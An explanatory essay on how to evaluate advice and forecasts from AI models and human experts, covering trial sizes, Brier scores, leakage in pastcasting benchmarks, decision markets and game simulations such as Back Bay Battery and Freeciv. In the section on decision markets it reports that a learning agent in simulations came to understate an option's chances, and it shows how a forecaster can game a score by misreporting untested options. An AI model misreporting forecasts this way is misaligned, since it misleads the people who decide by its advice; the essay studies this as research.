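Researchers often replace the result they care about with one that arrives sooner or happens more often. The two Penda studies show the risk of doing this. The first reported fewer errors in the notes, and the second found better notes but no clear improvement in patients. Both findings can be true, because most primary care patients recover anyway and even a real improvement in treatment may prevent few failures. Some of the improvement may also have been in the notes rather than in the care, since AI Consult prompts clinicians to fill gaps in their notes and the physicians who looked for errors saw only the notes.

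Deaths and hospital admissions would be harder to dispute, but the second study recorded only 33 among all its patients. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest change in such events could take more than 100,000 patients. They decided not to extend the trial.

Waiting longer for better measures also means that the tested model is more out of date when the results appear. The second Penda trial used a version of GPT-4o from May 2025, and its results came out 13 months later. Luettgau and colleagues published results in November 2025 for a version from May 2024. Agweyu and colleagues describe their findings as a benchmark for one moment rather than a fixed estimate of what such tools can do. A firm that measured the effect of AI advice on five-year profits would get results for a model that had been out of use for years.

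The method from Dane County partly solves this problem. Once a trial has collected its cases, researchers can run a newer model on them and calculate the best and worst results its decisions could have had, as they did with Llama 3. The range is narrow when the model mostly agrees with the judges and wide when it often disagrees. The method can't show how judges would have responded to the new model's advice, and finding that out would take another trial.

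### Too few decisions to randomise

A trial needs many more firms when some of them ignore the advice. If every firm in one group waits and every firm in the other launches at once, detecting the difference between success rates of 70% and 50% takes about 90 firms in each group. In the agency's trial, the memo changed the choice of only 30% of firms, which shrank the difference to six percentage points. By the same calculation, detecting that smaller difference takes about 1,050 firms in each group.

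An agency that supports thousands of small firms might have enough cases for a randomised trial of advice. A government deciding whether to sign a treaty does not, and few governments would agree to make half of their treaty decisions without advice. The nearest substitute would be to randomise access to an advisor across the many smaller decisions that the same officials make, such as which suppliers to use or how to schedule inspections. The results could show that the officials use the advisor well on routine matters. Applying those results to a treaty would require assuming that the advisor is equally useful there, which more trials on routine decisions would not test.

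## Scoring the forecasts inside advice

A firm or government that can't run a trial can still score the predictions behind the advice it receives. The product launch gives the firm only one result, but many of the predictions that led the advisor to recommend waiting will prove right or wrong within months.

### Turning a memo into predictions

A claim such as "competition is likely to increase" is hard to score because almost anything that happens will fit it. A checkable prediction needs a date, a probability and a description exact enough for two people to agree on whether the event happened. Suppose the advisor writes down three:

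- A rival will have a similar product on sale by 30 June: 20%.
- The cost of making each unit will fall by at least a tenth by 31 December: 80%.
- At least 60 of the first 100 trial customers will still be using the product after three months: 70%.

Forecasting questions need careful wording. One question in a test of AI forecasters asked whether a Nigerian union of university staff would declare a national strike of at least seven days between 15 October and 31 December 2025. The union had already begun a two-week strike on 13 October. The rules excluded strikes that began before the window, but the AI agent researching the question at first concluded that the answer was already yes. FutureSearch, the company that built the test, typically uses several hundred words to define what counts as a yes.

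The usual measure is the *Brier score*, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. If *p* is the forecast probability, and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, then

Brier score = (*p* − *y*)².

Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and a 50% forecast always scores 0.25. If all three of the advisor's events happen, the scores are 0.64, 0.04 and 0.09. Their average is 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% every time, mainly because the advisor did not expect the rival.

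The firm can also score the advisor's forecast that a delayed launch had a 70% chance of success. The product failed, so that forecast scores 0.49. The firm can never score the 50% forecast for an immediate launch, because that launch didn't happen.

### Why honest forecasts score best

The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. If the advisor believes the probability is *q* but reports *p*, then

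expected Brier score = *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The term *q*(1 − *q*) depends only on how uncertain the event is. The term (*p* − *q*)² is a penalty for misreporting, and it is zero when *p* equals *q*. An advisor who believes an event is 70% likely and says so expects a score of 0.21. Saying 90% instead, to sound more confident, raises the expected score to 0.25.

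Other reasonable-looking scores don't have this property. If the firm used the plain distance between forecast and result, an advisor who believed 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying so and 0.30 for claiming to be certain. Counting how often forecasts fall on the right side of 50% has a different fault, since it gives forecasts of 51% and 99% the same credit. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) advises against using this count as the main measure.

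The firm also can't compare advisors who answered different questions, because the formula gives different expected scores for different odds. An advisor who states the exact odds has an expected score of 0.25 on a coin toss, but 0.0475 on an event with a 5% chance. An advisor could therefore improve their average by filling the memo with safe predictions. Paleka and colleagues point out that foreseeing every one of those 5% events improves the score on them by less than 0.05, while a modest edge on the coin tosses can improve it by 0.10.

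Two qualities contribute to a good Brier score. *Calibration* is the match between probabilities and frequencies, so that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. *Refinement* is how well the forecasts separate the events that happen from those that don't. If a share *b* of all the events happen, then approximately

average Brier score = *b*(1 − *b*) + calibration error − refinement.

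Good calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. Paleka and colleagues imagine 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but tells us nothing about who is more likely to be chosen. Another gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the others. This forecaster looks badly calibrated, because one in five of the favourites won and a 10% forecast should come true one time in ten. But the second forecast is more useful, and it has a better Brier score, 0.0085 against 0.0099 (lower is better).

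### Testing forecasters on the recent past

The most trustworthy test is to collect forecasts of future events and wait for the outcomes. AI developers rarely want to wait months for a score, so many use *pastcasting*, in which a model forecasts events that have already resolved, using only material from before the outcomes were known. This gives a score within hours, but the score is reliable only if the model has no access to information from after the forecast date. Researchers call such access *leakage*.

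Paleka and colleagues found that leakage is hard to prevent. They searched for pages from before October 2024 and found one, supposedly from January, that mentioned the Nobel Peace Prize awarded that October. Search results can leak information even when the pages are correctly dated, because the search engine ranks them using newer data. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 gave prominence to the city's virology institute, which became famous only during the pandemic.

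A model may also have been trained on information about events after its official cutoff. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for GPT-4o, and the model normally answered that it had no knowledge of a meeting that year between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. The answer could have been a guess, since newspapers in October had discussed a November meeting.

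Sometimes a model can infer the answer to a test question from the fact that the answer is already known. Suppose a researcher in 2025 tests a model on a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the answer is already known, it must be no. Paleka and colleagues found a similar flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one published data set and at least 10% in another.

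*Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes Bench to the Future 2, a test designed to avoid these problems. Its 1,417 yes-or-no questions date from October 2025 and resolved by the end of that year. They include whether Pakistan's polio cases for 2025 would reach 35 and whether the UN Security Council would adopt a resolution on Gaza without an American veto. For each question, FutureSearch saved an average of about 10,100 web pages in advance. The agents can search only this frozen collection, so researchers can repeat the test later with the same information.

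The frozen pages do not help if the model's training data included the answers. Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data ran to January 2026, appeared to use information that nobody could have had in October. Each new generation of models therefore needs a new set of questions.

### Separating research from judgement

Liptay and colleagues tested agents built on four models whose training data ended before October 2025. Each agent received a short prompt asking it to research the question and give a probability. It typically made 10 to 20 searches or page reads, finished in five or six minutes, and cost between $0.14 and $0.55.

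A model can forecast poorly because it failed to find evidence or because it misjudged the evidence it found. To tell these causes apart, the researchers also gave all four models the same prepared research summaries and did not let them search.

| Model | Brier score, own research | Calibration error | Refinement | Brier score, same research for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.005 | 0.073 | 0.153 |
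| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.012 | 0.067 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.010 | 0.057 | 0.156 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 | 0.003 | 0.039 | 0.163 |

The calibration and refinement columns cover forecasts the agents made from their own research. Grok completed these forecasts for only 1,300 questions. About 27% of the events happened, so a forecaster who always answered 27% would have scored about 0.198, and every agent beat that. Grok had the best calibration but the worst overall score, because its forecasts distinguished least between one question and another.

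Claude Opus 4.6 led when it did its own research, but Gemini led when all the models had the same evidence. FutureSearch concludes that Opus is better at research and Gemini at judgement. The claim about judgement is less secure, because a longer prompt containing forecasting advice improved Gemini's score from 0.141 to 0.129 with the same research, a gain as large as its lead over Opus.

A firm could run this comparison on two human advisors by giving them the same file, but it would need many questions. With all 1,417 questions, the 95% confidence interval for Opus's lead over Gemini ran from 0.002 to 0.021. With 100, the intervals would be about four times as wide, and even the gap between Opus and Grok could be due to chance. A reader can spot a particular mistake in a memo with three predictions, but can't tell from them which of two competent advisors forecasts better.

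### Looking for bad reasoning behind bad forecasts

A good forecast can score badly, just as a good decision can turn out badly. A forecaster who rightly gives an event a 20% chance gets a Brier score of 0.64 if it happens, and hindsight bias may then lead a reviewer to find fault with sound reasoning.

Liptay and colleagues tried to avoid this by building a stronger forecaster as a standard of comparison. Its methods include averaging several runs, considering forecasts on related questions and correcting for known biases. On the 1,367 questions that all the systems completed, it scored 0.119, compared with 0.130 for the Opus agent. By the formula above, moving every forecast ten percentage points closer to the true probability would improve a score by 0.01. The researchers acknowledge that they may have tuned the system too closely to these questions.

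Expert human forecasters then examined 130 of the Opus agent's forecasts. About half were its least accurate overall, and the rest were those that did worst relative to the stronger forecaster. The experts thought most were of high quality, and found significant reasoning errors in 24. The other 106 scored poorly even though the experts found no significant errors in them.

The Nigerian strike was one of the 24. The Opus agent gave it a 72% chance and the stronger forecaster gave it 30%. No qualifying strike took place. The union's president had said that the next stage "will be total and there will be no going back". The agent treated this as a commitment, although the president had said at the same press conference that the union would meet again before deciding. The stronger forecaster gave more weight to progress in the negotiations and to the union's habit of giving the government a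 few extra weeks.

In another case, the Opus agent gave a Brazilian recycling bill a 30% chance of passing by the end of the year, mainly because the lower house had repeatedly scheduled votes and not held them. The stronger forecaster gave it 70%, reasoning that Brazil was about to host the UN climate summit and would want an achievement to present there. The bill passed 12 days before the summit opened. None of the agent's 17 searches mentioned the summit or the climate.

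In both cases, a reviewer could have seen the mistake in October. But this method does not remove the outcome from the review as completely as Liptay and colleagues suggest, because they used accuracy scores to choose both groups of forecasts. If the Nigerian union had gone on strike, the agent's 72% forecast would have scored well, and the experts would never have examined the reasoning behind it. It would be better to pick the questions on which the two forecasters disagreed most, regardless of the outcome, and hide the results from the experts. That would also catch forecasts that were right for the wrong reason, which the researchers admit their review missed.

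Liptay and colleagues also compared what the written explanations emphasised. Asking how the forecast might turn out wrong was one of the three most prominent elements in 38% of the stronger forecaster's explanations, but in fewer than 10% of any single agent's. The difference may partly reflect presentation, because the stronger forecaster had to follow a set structure and the others didn't.

### Thirty ventures on Kickstarter

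No human forecasters competed in Bench to the Future 2. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, a draft paper by Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), directly compares human and LLM forecasts on a business question, using 30 American technology projects that were raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Nobody knew yet how much each would raise, so leakage was not a concern.

Each model saw two projects at a time and predicted which would raise more. The 30 projects form 435 pairs, and each model judged every pair in both orders, making 870 comparisons. The researchers turned these into a ranking and compared it with the actual ranking. They gave the same information and the same kind of comparison to 346 managers recruited online, and asked three investors with MBAs to rank all 30 projects.

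The human rankings correlated with the actual ranking at between 0.04 and 0.45, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Several models exceeded 0.60. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.74 and ordered about 79% of the pairs correctly, compared with roughly 60% for the best human forecaster. Neither averaging many forecasts nor combining human and model forecasts did better than Gemini alone.

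The 870 comparisons cover only 30 fundraising outcomes, one per project, so they are not independent. Each project appears in 58 comparisons, and one that unexpectedly becomes a craze can make dozens of them wrong. With 30 outcomes, a standard approximation puts the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.74 at about 0.5 to 0.87, and for one of 0.45 at about 0.1 to 0.7. The intervals overlap, but everyone ranked the same projects, so a direct comparison is more precise than the overlap suggests. Csaszar and colleagues report that the differences are statistically significant. The 0.74 is probably slightly too high, because it is the result for the best of many models.

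The task may also suit language models unusually well. Csaszar and colleagues suggest that these models have absorbed patterns in how people respond, and the money raised on Kickstarter depends on how people respond to a pitch. The success of the firm's launch would also depend on its costs and what its rivals do.

### Are models better forecasters than people?

By 2024, researchers had suggested that language models could match or beat human forecasters. Paleka and colleagues urged caution because many of the test questions came from prediction websites, where people post their probabilities. A model that finds those probabilities can match the human crowd by copying it. Paleka and colleagues recommend giving models the crowd's forecast and measuring how much the models improve on it.

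The choice of questions also affects the comparison. In one breakdown of ForecastBench, a test that includes human forecasts, half of the 6,402 questions came from a single database of armed conflicts and followed a few templates. A high score on that test might be weak evidence of skill at predicting a competitor's plans.

A ranking can also reward gambling. Suppose that 20 questions all depend on an election that either party is equally likely to win. An honest forecaster answers 50% to each and scores 0.25. A gambler assumes that one party will win and answers every question with certainty. The gambler is equally likely to score 0 or 1, so the average is 0.5, twice as bad as the honest score, but the gambler still comes top half the time. A proper scoring rule rewards honesty in forecasters who want the best expected score, not in those who want to finish first. Paleka and colleagues suggest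 testing forecasters over several separate periods. Bench to the Future 2 covers only three months, so a few events could have affected many of its answers.

The Kickstarter result is good evidence that some models from 2025 could predict better than experienced managers on one kind of question. It does not show how models compare with the best human forecasters, who make forecasts regularly and track their accuracy. Bench to the Future 2 can't show this either, although its experts thought highly of the Opus agent's forecasts. Both studies also used models that developers have since replaced.

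### The option nobody tests

A scoring rule that works for forecasts can fail when someone acts on them. Suppose an expert knows that option A has a 60% chance of success and option B has a 10% chance. The firm asks for both probabilities, takes the option with the higher one and scores the expert's forecast for that option against the outcome. If the expert reports both probabilities honestly, the firm takes A, and the expected Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

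The expert can get a better expected score by reporting 5% for A and 10% for B. The firm then takes B, and its chance of success falls from 60% to 10%. The forecast for B is honest, and its expected score is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The lie about A doesn't hurt the expert's score, because nobody will find out how A would have turned out.

The expert gains because B is easier to predict. This can cause harm even if the expert never deliberately lies. If a firm keeps the advisors with the best Brier scores, it will tend to keep those who steer clients towards predictable options.

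In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed *decision markets*, in which traders forecast the result of each option and the organiser cancels all bets on the options not taken. Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that these markets do not reward honesty the way ordinary prediction markets do, as Chen, Kash and colleagues recount in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (2014).

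Chen and colleagues give the example of a company choosing between solar and wind power. The market gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind two-fifths, and it pays each trader for improving on the previous forecast. The last trader knows that solar's chance is one-third, and she accepts the market's forecast for wind. If she reports both honestly, the company will rightly choose wind, and she will earn nothing because she did not improve the wind forecast. If she corrects the solar forecast but also claims that wind is hopeless, the company will choose solar, and she can expect to be paid for the correction.

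Software can also learn to misreport its forecasts. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) describes simulations in which the organiser always took the option with the best forecast. Depending on its starting settings, a learning agent came either to report honestly or to understate an option's chances in certain situations.

### Choosing by lottery

The direct remedy is to give every option some chance of being taken, and to divide the expert's score by the chance of the option the firm takes. Analysts use the same weights when they estimate a new policy's results from old records. Suppose the firm takes the option with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time. An honest expert's expected score is 0.24 for A plus 0.09 for B, or 0.33. Reporting 5% for A worsens it to 0.63, because the firm will occasionally take A and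 multiply the score by ten.

Chen and colleagues proved that a decision market can't guarantee honest forecasts of every option unless every option has some chance of being taken. If two experts disagree only about an option the firm will never try, no result can show which of them is right. A payment based on results therefore can't give both a reason to report what they believe.

This honesty costs the firm money because the firm must sometimes choose the worse option. In the example, its chance of success falls from 60% to 55%, which costs $500,000 on average if success is worth $10 million. Choosing the worse option only 1% of the time would reduce the cost to $50,000. But the expert's score on that option would then be multiplied by 100, and if B succeeded after a forecast of 10%, the score would be 81. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023)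 describes the same trade-off, in which small probabilities make rewards highly variable and worst-case losses large.

The experts also have to believe the lottery is real. Few would believe a government might sign a treaty it thought harmful in order to keep its advisors honest. A lottery is much more acceptable for choosing which published studies to repeat. *Replication Markets* (2020) suggests a simple rule that gives each study a 5% chance of being repeated and multiplies the payoffs by 20 for those selected.

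*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* proposes asking experts to forecast a substitute measure, so that the decision maker can then simply choose the option that looks best. For the product launch, a suitable measure might be a customer survey whose results the firm will see whether or not it waits. This would help only if the survey predicted sales well.

### Paying for the recommendation

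The firm can avoid the lottery if it asks for less. A *decision scoring rule* of this kind pays one expert for a recommended option and a forecast of how that option will turn out. For a decision that either succeeds or fails, one rule that fits Chen and colleagues' construction is

payment = *y* − (*p* − *y*)²,

where *y* is 1 if the recommended option succeeds and 0 if it fails. The expert gets a bonus of 1 for success and loses the Brier score. If the option's true chance of success is *q*, an honest forecast earns *q* − *q*(1 − *q*) = *q*² on average. Recommending A therefore earns 0.36 and recommending B earns 0.01. The expert does best by recommending the option most likely to succeed and forecasting it honestly.

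Othman and Sandholm found rules like this for decisions with one good and one bad outcome, and Chen and colleagues extended them to other aims, including maximising expected value. Oesterheld and Conitzer study the same arrangement in *Decision Scoring Rules* and ask which payments make both the recommendation and the forecast honest.

The firm gives up any assurance about the rejected option. It can trust the 60% for A, but all it learns about B is that the expert thinks it is worse. If A becomes impossible the next day, the firm will have to ask the expert again. The expert's pay also depends partly on luck, since a good recommendation that fails earns less than one that succeeds.

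Chen and colleagues left open how to extend these rules to several experts. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes rules under which experts compete for a fixed total reward, so one gains only what others lose. Some of these rules still lead to a nearly optimal choice when the experts make small errors, but under another, even a slight error makes the choice random.

All of these payments are designed for experts who care only about the payment. If launching now would get an advisor hired to run the project, the advisor has another reason to favour that option. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) deals with experts who have a stake in the decision. Chen and colleagues describe an approach by Craig Boutilier that compensates such experts for what they lose when the firm picks an option they like less. The firm would need to know how large that loss is.

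### What a good forecaster may still miss

A small forecasting error can matter more than a large one. Suppose a firm can launch now, with a 50% chance of success, or wait, and success is worth $10 million either way. If the true chance of success after waiting is 70% and the advisor says 55%, the error adds 0.0225 to the expected Brier score, but the firm still correctly waits. If the true chance is 48% and the advisor says 52%, the error adds only 0.0016, but the firm waits when it should have launched, at an average cost of $200,000.

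The Brier score also doesn't measure whether the advisor considered the right options. An advisor who suggests a trial in one city may help the firm more than one who puts accurate probabilities on the two original options, but the suggestion would not improve the advisor's score.

Someone also has to choose the questions. The agents in Bench to the Future 2 were given questions with detailed rules. The advisor has to work out that a rival's arrival matters and is worth forecasting, and loses no points for never raising the subject. Liptay and colleagues suggest adding conditional questions, about what will happen if someone takes a certain step, because these may be more useful for strategic decisions. If nobody takes the step, such questions have no answer, and a grader could check only whether the forecasts were consistent with one another.

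The best choice also depends on the firm's needs, not just on the forecasts. Suppose two firms both accept that the chance of success is 50% now and 70% in a year. One has plenty of cash and should probably wait. The other has a loan due in six months and will go bankrupt unless it launches before then, so the 50% chance now is worth more to it than waiting. An advisor who told both firms to wait could have an excellent Brier score and still have given the second firm bad advice.

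## Simulated worlds that can be run again

The firm that waited a year cannot learn how an immediate launch would have gone, but a computer simulation of the same decision could show both potential outcomes. A researcher would save the simulated market on the day of the decision, run it forward with the firm waiting, then reload the saved copy and run it with the firm launching at once. Repeating each branch with fresh random events would also average out luck. If the true success rates were 70% and 50%, 1,000 runs of each branch from this single decision would estimate the 20-point gap with a standard error of about two points.

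However, the runs only show what happens in the simulated market, and the firm has to sell in the real one. Games do not have this problem because their rules define the game's whole world, and every player knows them.

### Grading moves by their value

Suppose two poker players have bet all their chips with one card to come. The pot holds 100 chips, and one player has an 80% chance of winning it but loses. An analyst can credit that player with 0.8 × 100 = 80 chips. Over many hands, these credits have the same average as the actual winnings, but they leave out the luck of the last card, which here has a standard deviation of 40 chips.

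The score still depends partly on the luck of the deal, because the 80% is calculated from both players' cards and the player could see only one hand. Someone who recklessly called a large bet and happened to be facing a bluff would get the same credit.

*Duplicate* deals remove much of the luck from card games. In duplicate bridge, several tables play the same deal, and the scorer compares each pair with the others who held the same cards. In two-player poker, two programs can play each deal twice, swapping cards for the second play. If one program wins 40 chips with the better hand and the other wins 60 with it, the second did better by 20. People would remember the cards, so a human match needs two players on each side, in separate rooms.

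AIVAT, a method that Neil Burch and colleagues published in 2018, corrects for luck throughout a hand and needs no second deal. It uses a program's estimates of what each position is worth. Whenever chance intervenes, AIVAT compares the average estimate over everything that could have happened with the estimate for what did happen:

corrected result = result + sum of (average estimate before the event − estimate after it).

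Suppose the program in the example guesses that the player's position is worth 90 chips after a good last card and 10 after a bad one. The average guess is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 10 = 74. After a bad card the corrected result is 0 + 74 − 10 = 64, and after a good one it is 100 + 74 − 90 = 84. The corrected results still average exactly 80, even though the guesses were wrong, and their standard deviation falls from 40 chips to 8. Better guesses would reduce it further.

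AIVAT applies the same correction to the random choices of any player whose strategy the analyst knows, such as a program that bluffs with a set probability. Burch and colleagues reported that AIVAT can cut the number of poker hands needed for a statistical conclusion by more than a factor of ten.

Even in chess, which has no element of chance, a player can make a bad move and win because the opponent makes a worse one. Analysts therefore use a chess engine to compare the position after the player's move with the position after the best available move. If the move lowers the chance of winning from 60% to 45%, they score it as a loss of 15 percentage points, whoever wins the game. The engine's estimates assume strong replies, so a risky move gets a lower score even if it would have worked against this particular opponent.

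All of these methods need either the odds of each chance event or a reliable value for each position. Poker players can work out the odds of drawing a card because they know what is in the deck, but nobody knows the odds that a rival company will cut its price.

### A battery company with two products

Business simulations supply the missing odds by inventing a market. *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) used a teaching exercise called Back Bay Battery to compare 21 proprietary and 13 open-source language models. The player manages a battery maker for eight simulated years. At the start, an established type of battery brings in about 80% of revenue, and a new type, the supercapacitor, brings in the rest.

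Each year the model receives sales figures, customer preferences and market news. It replies with an explanation of its strategy and 14 numbers that set sales forecasts, prices and research spending. Research spending can't exceed 3% of forecast revenue. The simulation fires a player who misses the sales forecast by half in one year or loses money three years in a row.

Around the fourth year, cheap foreign competition cuts sales of the established battery. Research on the supercapacitor earns nothing for several years, but its sales can grow very fast once performance passes a threshold. The best results usually come from protecting the old business while making modest, early investments in the new one.

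Solutions to the exercise are online, so a model might win by recalling them. Allen and McDonald therefore renamed the company, its products and its customers and rewrote the briefing. When they asked six models how to win at Back Bay Battery, four gave detailed descriptions that matched the teaching materials. None could give useful advice about the simulation under its new name. But this test gave the models only the name, and a model playing the game sees the whole situation, which it might still recognise.

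For comparison, the researchers had the first attempts of 249 students near the end of an MBA at a leading American university. The students played in their own time and probably knew what to look for, because their course covered established firms facing new technologies. Some of the later students may also have used AI despite instructions not to.

The main score gave equal weight to total profit, total revenue and final-year revenue from the supercapacitor. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did much worse than the average student. OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest score, and o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash also beat the student average. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did better on tests of science and conversation, scored below the student average. They made high profits from the old battery but neglected the new one. In one explanation, GPT-5 said it would pause all research on the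 new product "due to long lead times and poor fit with current market requirements". The open-source models generally scored well below the proprietary ones.

Allen and McDonald see this as a weakness in how the most advanced models of 2025 handled strategic uncertainty, but their further tests make that less clear. In an easier version, where the player can't be fired, GPT-5.2 came first and o3-mini did noticeably worse. Much of o3-mini's success in the harder version had come from cautious pricing that kept it from being fired, and it often invested very little in the new battery. GPT-5 and o3 still neglected the new battery in the easier version, so the pattern held for those models but not for every newer one.

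The score also depends on aims the models were not given. A simulator can calculate the results of each choice, but someone has to decide which results are better. The standard prompt did not say whether profit, revenue or growth mattered most, and GPT-5 would have ranked much higher if the score had counted only profit. When the researchers told the models to prioritise the new technology, GPT-5 improved slightly, while o3-mini overinvested and did much worse.

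Back Bay Battery also assumes that the old product declines and that early investment in the new one can pay off. Many real technologies never succeed, and GPT-5's caution would have been right for those. A simulation with only one kind of future can't distinguish good judgement from a habit that happens to suit that future.

### Changing one fact in a saved game

Allen and McDonald scored whole eight-year runs. To test a single counterfactual, a researcher has to change one thing and hold the rest fixed. FOCUS, a programme run by the intelligence research agency IARPA, studied how well people answer counterfactual questions that an intelligence analyst might ask, such as how history would have differed if a government had acted differently on a certain date. It tested such answers by having hundreds of people make predictions about complex simulations. IARPA says the programme improved analysts'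 ability to learn from the past, but its public summary includes no accuracy figures.

In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) put similar questions to language models and published the scores. They used Freeciv, a free strategy game in which civilisations found cities, develop technology and fight wars. Each forecaster receives a report on a game at turn 60, with about 300 lines of text and sometimes maps. The game then continues without the forecaster seeing it.

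The main test has 4,655 yes-or-no questions about what will happen in 11 game worlds 30 to 210 turns ahead. In one world, a civilisation called Komi has about 19 cities at turn 60, and one question is whether it will have more than 25 at turn 240. Other questions require a numerical range as the answer, such as a range for the likely size of a treasury. The models answered questions about the current state of the game almost perfectly, so they could read the reports.

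They were much worse at forecasting. The nine models that Lee and colleagues examined most closely had Brier scores, where lower is better, between 0.220 for GPT-5.1 and 0.313 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Answering 50% to everything would score 0.25. The models averaged 0.205 on questions 30 turns ahead but 0.264 on those 210 turns ahead, so they would have scored better on the longest-range questions by answering 50% every time. Ten people who tried 24 of the numerical questions did no better, as a group, than a forecaster who gave every range of answers the same probability.

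The researchers created a second branch by copying a saved game, changing the copy and letting it continue. In one test they switched a civilisation's government to a republic, and in another they added 500 gold to its treasury. They told the models about the change, asked for new forecasts and scored these against the altered game. All nine models forecast the altered game better when they knew what had changed. The average improvement ranged from 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and from 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

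A model might change its forecasts just because a question begins with "if". Lee and colleagues checked this with Claude Opus 4.5, which was not one of the nine. Its Brier score was 0.169 on the original questions, 0.165 when they added a condition that changed nothing, and 0.360 with the real switch to a republic. The model was therefore responding to the content of the condition. But the last score is much worse, so the check doesn't show that the model responded correctly. Lee and colleagues don't explain why its forecasts got worse, and the altered game may have been harder to predict.

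The researchers describe these experiments as demonstrations, and they still score each forecast against a single outcome. They propose running the same starting position many times with different random events and comparing the forecast with how often the event happens. If it happened in 68 of 100 runs, a 70% forecast would have an error of (0.70 − 0.68)² = 0.0004. Scored against one run, the same forecast gets 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Repeated runs would remove most of the outcome noise that makes real forecasts so slow to grade, but the researchers haven't tried this yet.

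The large number of questions also makes it easy to overlook how few worlds there are. Each world supplies over 400 questions, and one early war could determine the answers to many of them.

### Do better forecasts lead to better advice?

*CIVWORLDBENCH* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a larger set of 475 Freeciv worlds to test whether a better forecaster is also a better advisor. Eleven models made forecasts, inferred hidden facts such as how aggressive each civilisation was, and predicted the effects of changes to saved games.

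The researchers continued each saved game with a real change, with a trivial one and with no change. Most models predicted the direction of the effect better than chance, and Claude Opus 5 was right 65% of the time when it could see the whole map. But nearly all the models misjudged the size of effects so badly that predicting no effect would have been more accurate. They shifted their forecasts about as much for trivial changes as for real ones, a fault that would lead an advisor to make every option look important.

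To test advice, Li and colleagues had Qwen3.8-Flash-Next play 76 games from turn 60 to turn 210. It played each game alone, then with forecasts and advice from a second copy of itself, then with help from Kimi K3. Its average score was 157.5 when it played alone. The average was 6.5 points higher with advice from its copy (95% interval −4.2 to 17.3) and 3.3 points higher with advice from Kimi K3 (−8.5 to 15.1), although Kimi K3 was the better forecaster. Either gain could be due to chance.

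A shorter experiment took one decision from each of 36 games the model had played without an adviser. The playing model wrote a plan, then revised it either by itself or with help from one of four advisers. The researchers ran each plan four times from the same saved position, for 20 turns each time. In the table, the forecasting score runs from 0%, for simple reference forecasts, to 100%, for an estimate of the best possible performance. The gain is the number of points by which the advised plan beat the one the model revised alone.

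| Adviser | Forecasting score | Gain from advice | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 36.6% | −0.66 | −2.70 to 1.33 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33.5% | +1.28 | −0.47 to 3.11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 29.7% | +1.40 | −0.26 to 3.00 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 24.1% | +0.19 | −1.38 to 1.69 |

The best forecaster gave the least useful advice. Li and colleagues suggest that useful advice depends more on reading opponents and predicting the effects of actions, which Opus and Sol did better. Four advisers are too few to establish this, and no adviser's gain is clearly above zero. The 1.94-point difference between Opus and Kimi (interval 0.55 to 3.54) is more convincing, although it is one of several comparisons the researchers made.

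Choosing plans by their scores in reruns worked better than choosing them by forecasts. For each game, the researchers picked the best of the six plans by its score in two runs, then measured it in the other two. This did 2.36 points better than choosing only between the original plan and the one the model revised alone (interval 0.80 to 4.19), so the advisers had added some good plans. When the researchers picked plans by an adviser's forecasts, there was no clear gain with any adviser. Outside a game, a firm usually has only forecasts to choose by.

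One game shows how a poor forecaster can give good advice. The playing model had nine cities and was about to abandon two because it treated their loss as certain. Opus pointed out that the 100% figure was the chance of losing them if the enemy attacked, and recommended spending the remaining gold to defend another city that was likely to be attacked next. The revised plan averaged 124 points after 20 turns, compared with 102 for the original. But Opus had forecast about 155 points for the original plan, with a 10% chance of a score below 132, and the four runs of that plan ended between 83 and 111.

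Li and colleagues also describe a case where Sol gave a 7% chance that the player would lose a city and recommended extra defences. The playing model followed the advice, slowed its research and scored eight points less than under its original plan. No city fell under either plan. The researchers call this a failed revision, but a 7% risk would fail to appear in four independent runs about 75% of the time. Their four runs were not fully independent, because they restarted the game without changing its random seed. The defences may have been a waste, or sensible insurance against something that didn't happen. A few hundred properly randomised runs could settle this, but with only four, the researchers are still judging the decision by its results.

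### Does skill in a simulation carry over?

The main objection to all these tests is that an advisor could do well in a world with fixed rules and still fail where nobody knows the rules and people adapt. The available evidence comes from comparing models' scores in games with their scores on real forecasting questions.

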